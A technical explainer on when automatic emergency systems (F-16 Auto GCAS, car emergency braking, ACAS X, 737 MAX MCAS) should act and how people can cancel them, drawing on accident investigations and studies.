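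In the basic test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator fully. The system must prevent a collision or reduce the impact speed by at least 30%. Crashes of this kind involving older drivers have caused great public concern in Japan, which will require the systems in new automatic cars from September 2028.

Few drivers have a good reason to accelerate hard at a wall one metre away, so the command is strong evidence of a mistake. But a driver trapped on a level crossing may have to break through the barrier. Sensors can reliably measure a short distance to a wall, but they may not show whether an obstacle is safe to drive through. Designers should therefore test the system on barriers, tall grass and snow as well as walls.

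### Drones near restricted airspace

For more than a decade, the Chinese manufacturer DJI used satellite positioning to prevent many of its drones from entering areas around airports and other sensitive sites. This geofencing was rule-based, and pilots with permission to fly in these areas had to ask DJI to unlock the drone. In January 2025, the company replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

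DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the operator, and that the FAA does not require geofencing. US drones must now broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find offenders. Automatic blocks had sometimes delayed police, firefighters and other operators who had permission to fly. Critics replied that the blocks had stopped careless beginners, who are most likely to dismiss a warning they don't understand. Days before the US announcement, a small DJI drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service.

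Satellite positioning is accurate enough to enforce a hard limit around most airports. It is harder to know where the boundary currently is and who may cross it. Authorities can close the airspace around a wildfire within minutes, but drones helping to fight the fire need to enter it. A single rule for all restricted airspace therefore suits neither airports nor wildfires. DJI could have kept the block around busy runways, where the boundary rarely changes and few drone pilots have permission to fly, and let authorised operators unlock it in advance.

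## Setting the trigger for last-second emergency action

An emergency system does nothing for almost the whole journey, then takes control for a few seconds. It must act late enough to avoid interrupting people who were about to avoid the danger themselves, but early enough to prevent the crash. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter is one of the clearest examples of how to choose that moment.

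### How the F-16 pulls itself away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Engineers call this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Auto GCAS is rule-based. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, describes a continuous comparison between a predicted flight path and the terrain, which leads to a recovery in five steps:

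1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
2. It builds a profile of the ground from elevation data stored on board.
3. As long as the predicted path stays clear of the profile, the system leaves the pilot alone.
4. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot, who can also end the recovery at any time.

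The trigger is the latest moment at which the recovery will still work, and the aircraft's height at that moment varies greatly. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) might have an autopilot that needs 1.5 seconds to roll it upright. In a 30-degree dive, it descends 150 metres during the roll and about 140 more during a 5-g pull-up, so recovery has to start by about 290 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, the same recovery takes about 770 metres. A fixed trigger height would therefore be far too high for the shallow dive or fatally low for the steep one.

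If the system instead warned the pilot and allowed two seconds to react, the trigger would rise to about 490 metres in the shallow dive and 1,120 metres in the steep one. At those heights, a pilot attacking a ground target might still be fully in control. Automatic action can therefore interrupt normal flying less often than a warning would.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor repeatedly called "Two recover" over the radio, but the student could not hear that or any other warning. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled itself upright and climbed.

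### Why avoiding nuisance ranks above preventing the crash

Airman Magazine lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons attacks, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions with the ground.

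Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last for two reasons. An unneeded 5-g pull could cause a fatal collision with another aircraft in the formation. Pilots can also switch off a system that keeps spoiling their attacks. If a sensitive version could prevent 98% of crashes into terrain but a fifth of pilots disabled it, it would prevent about 78%. A less sensitive version that prevented 90% and that nobody disabled would save more pilots.

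The requirements conflict only in a narrow band of heights. In the 30-degree dive above, an alert pilot willing to pull 8 g needs about 60 metres less height for the pull-up than the autopilot does at 5 g. Within that band, activating the system may interrupt a pilot who is in control, but waiting may kill one who is unconscious. Under the priority order, the engineers should favour the pilot who is in control, even though the unconscious pilot has more to lose.

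Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, defend this ranking but argue that good design can practically eliminate nuisance activations. They developed their criteria for a nuisance using a related system that lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery by hand. Engineers then adjusted the trajectory predictions and height buffers to both widen protection and reduce nuisances. By late 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine.

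### Pilots saved, and crashes the system could not prevent

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. Both counts already exceed the forecast for pilots.

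The counts include only successes, so they don't give a success rate. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, but that is a claim about what the system can do, not a comparison of equipped and unequipped aircraft. The evidence for individual saves is better, because a recording of the pilot's display can show whether the pilot or the autopilot began the recovery.

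Some pilots died because their aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS. Air Force Magazine reports that the system first saved a pilot, during a strafing attack, in the same month that another F-16 pilot died, when the Air Force had only begun to retrofit the fleet. In April 2019, a Japanese F-35 dived into the Pacific, killing its pilot. Japan's air force believed the pilot had been disoriented. Lockheed Martin planned to start installing Auto GCAS on the F-35 two months after the crash.

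The system also depends on its map and its estimate of its own position. It cannot react to an obstacle missing from the stored data, and it does not respond to other aircraft, for which the Air Force and Lockheed Martin have developed a separate system.

The Air Force could have had the system sooner. Airman Magazine reports that it was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of data on crashes caused by disorientation. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, found that the study he was given counted accidents without flying hours, so nobody could calculate an accident rate from it. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

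### Time to collision in a car

A car's automatic emergency braking needs a similar calculation. Its designers commonly use time to collision, the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, toward a stopped car 28 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

If the brakes take a time t to build up pressure and then slow the car at a steady rate a, a car travelling at speed v toward a stationary obstacle needs this distance to stop:

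d = vt + v² / (2a)

Dividing by v gives the latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent contact:

T = t + v / (2a)

The table uses a build-up time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Latest braking point, dry road | Latest braking point, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16 m, 1.2 s | 28 m, 2.0 s |
| 80 km/h | 38 m, 1.7 s | 68 m, 3.1 s |
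| 100 km/h | 57 m, 2.0 s | 105 m, 3.8 s |

A car often cannot measure how slippery the road is until it brakes. If its designer assumes a dry road, the car will sometimes brake too late, but assuming a wet road makes it brake while many drivers still have plenty of time to act.

Higher speeds also make the trigger harder to set, because drivers can steer as well as brake to avoid a collision. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres to the side, whatever its forward speed. The last moment to brake comes only 0.3 seconds before the last moment to steer at 50 km/h, but more than a second before it at 100 km/h. During that second, the sensors may not be able to distinguish a driver who is about to overtake a stopped car from one who has not noticed it. A system that must avoid every collision at high speed therefore has to brake for some drivers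 who were about to steer around the car.

Time to collision can also be misleading when the car ahead is moving. If both cars travel at the same speed, it is infinite even when they are two metres apart, and it can drop sharply as soon as the leading car brakes. A practical system therefore also has to estimate how quickly the car ahead is slowing.

### Crashes avoided and needless braking

The largest study of emergency braking in real-world driving comes from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 49% overall (Automotive Dive, *AEB tech has led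 to fewer rear-end crashes*). The reduction rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*).

The reduction in crashes was much smaller for people outside cars. Systems that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had earlier estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, which NHTSA cited when it wrote its braking rule. The two figures cover different groups and vehicles, but anyone using the higher one in a safety case should explain why it applies.

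These studies measure how many crashes the systems prevent. They contain little evidence on needless braking, because braking that only frightens a driver leaves no police report. Evidence on wrong activations comes mainly from complaints and recalls.

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly. According to TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking Issue* (2026), Hyundai had received 376 reports about the braking system, or about one for every 1,100 vehicles. In four of them, another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. Many drivers who experienced needless braking probably never reported it.

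The cars may have been braking for real objects. Hyundai described the camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), and the cars could brake earlier than their drivers expected. The new software changes when the cars brake and at what distance from the vehicle ahead. A system can detect a real car and still activate wrongly if the driver has already seen it and has time to slow down.

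Paccar's recall of more than 6,000 trucks in November 2026 involved a different fault. The radar software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left, so a truck could brake for an object in the next lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports eight complaints and no injuries, and Paccar estimates that 0.1% of the trucks have the defect. Retuning the trigger would not have corrected this error, though a second sensor might have caught it.

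False activations in heavy trucks have done more harm. According to Land Line, NHTSA had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activation when it opened an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023. The reports included 24 crashes, 13 alleged injuries and one death. A loaded truck also needs more distance to stop than a car, so its system has to act earlier and on weaker evidence. The right moment to act depends on the load, and liquid moving in a tanker changes how the truck should brake.

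### The US braking rule, FMVSS 127

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. Vehicles must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the rule would save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries a year.

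The original deadline for the automatic emergency braking mandate was 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers, with an extra year for small manufacturers (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Although the press release uses the word "extends", the change is a proposal open to comment, so manufacturers should plan for 2029 until NHTSA adopts a final rule. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the risks it creates.

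Carmakers sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. Their trade group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and that cars built to it would drive erratically, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls extending the compliance deadline unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking.

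The 90% figure does not rebut the carmakers' objection, because their voluntary commitment of 2016 covered braking at low speed, and NHTSA found that most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models also had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. But the carmakers also need evidence for their prediction of erratic driving, because a system with better sensors could brake earlier without increasing needless braking.

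The rule includes tests for false braking when a car drives over a steel plate in the road and when it drives between two parked cars. Passing them shows that the car can handle these two known causes, but not whether it brakes needlessly once in a thousand encounters or once in a million. The earlier threshold calculation for overrides depends on that rate.

### The collision in Tempe

Uber made the opposite error with a test car in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

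| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
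| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the lane, recognised the danger and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended; it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0 | The car hit her at 39 mph |

The software combined learned components with written rules. It could not classify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Each time it changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. As a result, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a newly detected object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

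Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the system confirmed the danger, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

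When the system recognised the danger and the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was already too late to stop. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s², and by the formula above, a car travelling at 43 mph would have to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact, even if its brakes responded instantly. Immediate braking at the 7 m/s² limit could still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph and given Herzberg a little more time to move clear.

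The human operator was supposed to be the backup. She had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to react to it.

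The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving so that the two would not conflict. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept more of Volvo's safety functions active.

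Uber was right to worry about false alarms, since Hyundai's false alarms later led to four crashes. But a designer who suppresses an emergency action has to show that something else can take its place in the time left. Uber relied on a person who had no useful warning.

### How ACAS X calculates when to alert

ACAS X, the successor to the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, replaces a fixed warning time with a calculation of whether to act now or wait. Mykel Kochenderfer and other engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method for the FAA. They began with a probability model of how two aircraft might change their climb or descent from one second to the next, and how quickly pilots would follow an advisory. Then they assigned a penalty to each outcome. A near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very high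 penalty. An alert carries a small penalty, and reversing an earlier advisory carries a larger one.

The model describes a situation, s, by the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation and any advisory already in force. For each situation, a computer finds the lowest expected cost:

J(s) = the minimum over all actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

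C(s, a) is the immediate cost of an action, such as alerting or staying silent. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one second later, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft meet, when the cost of each outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. Engineers store the results in a table, and the equipment on the aircraft looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

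An invented example shows why the best action changes as the aircraft approach. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 units and an alert costs 10.

| Time left | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting one second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 for the alert, plus a 0.02% collision risk: 12 | 10% chance of still needing an alert, which would then cost 10 plus a 0.25% risk: 3.5 |
| 20 seconds | 10 for the alert, plus a 0.5% collision risk: 60 | 70% chance of still needing an alert, which would then cost 10 plus a 1% risk: 77 |

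At 30 seconds, the aircraft will probably separate without help, and an alert a second later would work almost as well, so the system can wait. At 20 seconds, the conflict is less likely to resolve itself and each second matters more, so the system should alert. The simple cost threshold for an override does not account for the option to wait, because it compares acting now with not acting at all.

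In its developers' simulations, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS and had a lower risk of collision, because it stays silent in encounters that will probably resolve themselves and alerts earlier in those that will not. The result still depends on the penalties the engineers chose. Raising the penalty for an alert makes alerts rarer and collisions more likely, so the engineers adjusted the penalties repeatedly and tested each version on large sets of simulated encounters.

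ACAS X does not learn from data, and the same inputs always produce the same advisory. Unlike TCAS, however, its software has no line that sets when to alert, so an assessor has to examine the model, the cost function and the finished table. If real pilots respond more slowly than the modelled ones, the advisories in the table will be optimised for the wrong response time.

### Acting early or acting surely

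Waiting is most useful when it brings better information before the last chance to act. An F-16's safety system can wait until the final moment because mountains do not move and the aircraft's possible paths narrow as it descends. A pedestrian at the kerb can step forward or back within half a second, so a car may reach its latest braking point before it is clear whether she will enter the road.

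Better equipment can ease this conflict. Brakes that build pressure 0.1 seconds faster let the system wait 0.1 seconds longer. A camera that recognises a pedestrian earlier gives the system more time to check before it has to act. Slow recognition was part of the failure at Tempe, where the car detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it recognised the danger.

A system can also start with a weak action while it checks whether a strong one is necessary. Ignoring the time the brakes take to respond, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres if it brakes fully at once. If it spends a second checking without slowing and then brakes fully, it needs 26 metres. Braking gently at 3 m/s² during that second reduces this to 20 metres, recovering almost half the distance lost by waiting. A needless second of gentle braking would do little harm in most cars, though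 a bus with standing passengers would need a lower setting. The brake lights would also come on a second before any hard braking, giving the driver behind time to react.

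## Letting the person cancel or resist the override

An emergency system will sometimes brake, steer or push an aircraft's nose down when it should not, and the person at the controls is then the last safeguard. People can die fighting a faulty system if its action is too hard to cancel, but if cancelling is too easy, a startled driver can stop a manoeuvre that would have saved someone's life.

### How a person cancels

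The designer first has to choose which input cancels the override. It can be the ordinary controls, so that pushing against an autopilot disconnects it, or a separate button. People in trouble reach for the ordinary controls without thinking, so cancelling that way is quick but also easy to do by accident. A separate button is harder to press by mistake, but the person must first work out which system is acting and remember where its button is.

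If a person can cancel the override by pushing or pulling the ordinary controls, the force required must be greater than an accidental knock but within the weakest user's strength. US rules for large airliners (14 CFR 25.143) limit the force a pilot must apply to the column to 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, 50 pounds for a short time with one hand, and 10 pounds for long periods. The rule-based autopilot on the Airbus A300-600 disconnected in most modes at 15 kilograms of force, or 33 pounds. A pilot can apply that briefly with one hand but is unlikely to do so by accident. The designer can also require the force to last for a set time. Half a second filters out most knocks, but a car at 60 km/h travels eight metres in that time.

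After a person cancels an override, the system may need to act again, for example if a second pedestrian steps out behind the first. But if it restarts because a faulty sensor is still giving the same false reading, the person has only paused it. A safer rule is to require new evidence before a restart, such as a matching reading from an independent sensor.

Jalaeian and colleagues ask that displays show the current mode, what the automation does in that mode and what will make it change. They add that a mode change should not make the system unstable. This matters when a person cancels an override, because they are often pushing hard against the system when its force stops, and the wheel or an aircraft's nose can jump in the direction of the push. The system can prevent this by fading out its force over a fraction of a second. It also has to deal with anything else it has moved, such as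 an aircraft's trim.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

An airliner's pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The whole tailplane, or stabiliser, can also tilt to trim the aircraft, so that the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling. On the A300 the stabiliser has about three times the elevators' area, so it overpowers them if the two oppose each other for long enough.

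China Airlines flight 140 was approaching Nagoya at night with 271 people on board. The official Japanese account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), gives the sequence below. The last column shows the stabiliser's nose-up angle.

| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggers the go-around lever, and thrust increases | 5.3° |
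| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which enter go-around mode while the co-pilot is pushing the nose down | 5.3° |
| 13 to 31 | The co-pilot keeps pushing, and the autopilots trim the other way | Rises to 12.3°, near its limit |
| 44 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet | 12.3° |
| 52 | The stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose | 12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the control wheel fully forward, but the aircraft starts to climb | 12.3° |
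| 66 | The captain adds thrust to go around, with the nose already 21.5° up | 12.3°, then decreasing |
| 86 | The aircraft, now stalled, peaks at about 1,730 feet | 7.4° |
| 100 | It hits the ground, killing 264 people | About 8° |

The co-pilot's push would have disconnected the autopilot in most other modes. In go-around mode, it only overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators, and the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. While the aircraft was capturing the landing beam, pilots could also push to help the autopilot. The commission thought this feature, or the captain's experience on the Boeing 747, might have led the crew to believe they could safely push against the autopilot throughout the approach.

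The co-pilot also tried to relieve the force with his trim switch. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the accident, explains that the switch did nothing while the autopilot was engaged. When he disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had moved it over its last 30 seconds of operation. The captain then took over without knowing the stabiliser's position and trimmed only intermittently.

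A warning sound might have alerted the pilots. Airbus had originally designed the aircraft to make a noise whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked it to reduce the noise during automatic landings, when it sounded too often, and Airbus responded by disabling it whenever the autopilot was in command. The remaining clues in the dark cockpit were a position indicator and a turning wheel beside the pilots' seats.

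The commission also criticised the crew for misunderstanding the autopilot, communicating poorly and leaving the captain's takeover too late. But other crews had had the same problem in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It stalled and climbed again repeatedly before the crew recovered, and for much of that time they believed the autopilot was still engaged.

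In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force to the controls. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", so China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed repair. The commission believed that the modification would have prevented the conflict at Nagoya, but noted that a crew pushing against the autopilot below 400 feet could still put the aircraft out of trim. French and US authorities required changes to the autopilot within months of the accident. Under the current US rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, an autopilot must not create a hazard when pilots push against it. The rule also limits how much the flight path may be disturbed when the autopilot disconnects.

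### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a rule-based function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of the speed trim system, which improves how the aircraft handles in pitch. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

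The pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds later, it moved the stabiliser again. Each activation started from the stabiliser's current position, so if a pilot trimmed back 1.5 degrees after each full activation, the aircraft would be four degrees out of trim after four cycles.

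Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling against a runaway trim stopped it, but Boeing disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active because it wanted MCAS to work while a pilot was pulling. Pilots could cut all electric trim with two switches between their seats, but they first had to recognise the problem as a trim failure, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

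On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switches, then handed control to the co-pilot, whose trim inputs were shorter. The nose-down trim built up until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Fortune (2018) reported that the pilots had pulled with as much as 100 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that the certification rule permits for a short time with two hands.

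Fortune also reported that the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same failures and landed safely after using the cut-out switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. This way of cancelling the override worked for people who identified it in time, but it is a weak defence against a fault that can kill within minutes.

The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019 also found the switches. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report gives the trim positions below, on a scale where one unit is one degree and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

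| Seconds after first activation | Event | Trim position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | MCAS activates | Falls from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 | A pilot trims the nose up briefly | 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS activates again | Falls to 0.4 |
| 28 | A pilot trims the nose up for longer | 2.3 |
| 35 to 41 | The crew cut the electric trim, and a third MCAS command has no effect | About 2.3 |
| 191 | With electric trim apparently restored, a pilot makes two brief nose-up inputs | Rises from 2.1 to 2.3 |
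| 200 | MCAS activates again | Falls to 1.0 in about five seconds |

The aircraft crashed less than half a minute after MCAS last activated. Cutting power to the electric trim motor had stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser too far nose-down, as disconnecting the autopilot at Nagoya had left it too far nose-up. The manual wheel didn't help at that speed, so the crew needed the motor, but restoring its power also let MCAS use it.

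### How Boeing redesigned MCAS

The FAA's final review of the 737 MAX (2020) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim as separate safety issues, each of which required its own change.

| Original fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors, and switch the function off if they disagree |
| MCAS acted again after a pilot trimmed against it | It activates once for each rise in the angle of attack |
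| Repeated commands could exceed what the elevators could counter | A limit on its total trim lets pilots keep control with the column alone |
| Many crews had no working alert when the sensors disagreed | All aircraft display an "AOA Disagree" alert |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Manuals describe it, and pilots practise the failure in a simulator |

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that the comparison now takes place after the flight computers have processed the readings, so it can also catch processing errors. If MCAS is switched off because the sensors disagree, it will not activate even if the angle of attack really is too high. That is a reasonable trade-off because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

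Leeham News argues that very little had to change to make a wrong activation harmless. This is persuasive for the limits on repetition and total trim, because a single limited push would have been a nuisance even with a false sensor reading. Comparing the sensors makes wrong activations rarer, but two sensors can still fail together, as they did on the Lufthansa A321. An assessor should therefore ask whether a pilot could survive the worst wrong activation, however unlikely the manufacturer considers it.

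### The three-second assumption

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop a wrong MCAS activation. It followed FAA guidance that they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS could move the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

This assumption also affected how much redundancy the system needed. Boeing classified a wrong activation as "major", a category less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it expected the crew to deal with it. Indonesia's investigators found that, given the repeated activations, the assumption was incorrect and inconsistent with that classification. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes them as saying that the assumption was nevertheless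 "consistent with current industry guidelines". Other manufacturers could therefore have made the same mistake while following those guidelines.

Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the trim movement, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not simulated a false angle-of-attack reading as the cause. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a continuous stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had to find the trim problem among several alarms, some of them false.

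In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that when manufacturers predict how pilots will respond to a failure, they account for every alert it can set off. The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft included simulator trials with airline crews of differing experience. More importantly, the redesigned MCAS depends much less on how fast pilots react, because they can hold the nose up with the column while they work out what is wrong. A new applicant should ask the FAA which response times it now accepts, then test the design with crews who respond more slowly.

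According to the FAA, the A300's designers similarly expected that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long. Both assumptions depend on pilots understanding what the system is doing, and both accidents began because the pilots didn't understand this.

### When the person is wrong

Jalaeian and colleagues cite the 737 MAX in support of their rule that people must always be able to take full control. The crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 is evidence against making this too easy. The aircraft slowed until its stall warning activated. The captain pulled the control column back, and the aircraft stalled. A rule-based stick pusher then correctly moved the column forward to lower the nose, but the captain pulled against it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

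The Colgan captain and the Lion Air pilots all pulled back on the column against an automatic command to lower the nose, but the Colgan aircraft was stalling and the Lion Air jet was not. A computer could have distinguished the two cases by comparing sensors, since the Lion Air jet's two angle-of-attack readings differed by 21 degrees, but not by measuring how hard the pilots pulled. How strongly a system resists a person should therefore depend on how good its evidence is.

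### Drivers who fight automatic steering

A driver who feels the steering wheel turn by itself may grip it and turn it back. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured how much this hinders emergency steering in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*. They put 48 drivers in a simulator with the speed fixed at 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead, and a rule-based system steered around them.

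The drivers were in three groups of 16. In two groups, a motor turned the wheel and the driver could resist it. The motor was weak in one group and strong in the other. Holding the wheel 30 degrees away from the system's chosen angle took about 3 newton-metres of torque against the weak motor and 10 against the strong one. In the third group, the system disconnected the wheel from the tyres, so resistance had no effect.

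Each driver met eight obstacles that the system handled correctly, then one failure. For half of each group, the system failed to steer around an obstacle. For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid.

| Steering system | Collisions when it worked | Collisions when it did not act | Collisions when it steered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
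| Strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Wheel disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Drivers with the weak motor spoiled many of the system's correct manoeuvres but could usually correct a wrong one. Drivers with the strong motor said they had recognised the wrong manoeuvre but found it hard to overpower the system in time. When the system did not act, the differences were not statistically significant.

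These results give a rough way to choose between the motors. If f is the share of activations that are wrong, the collision rates are:

Weak motor: 0.227 × (1 − f) + 0.375 × f

Strong motor: 0.047 × (1 − f) + 0.875 × f

The two are equal when f is about 0.26, so a strong motor is better if fewer than about a quarter of activations are wrong, and a weak one is better above that. In the earlier example of an emergency detector, 9% of activations were wrong when the two checks were fully independent, which favours the strong motor. When the checks shared a tenth of their false alarms, 91% were wrong, which strongly favours the weak one.

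The exact threshold is very uncertain because only eight drivers in each group experienced the wrong manoeuvre. All were aged 20 to 30, and the researchers had told them that the system would always help. The calculation also treats every collision as equally harmful, although hitting an oncoming car may kill more people than hitting a deer.

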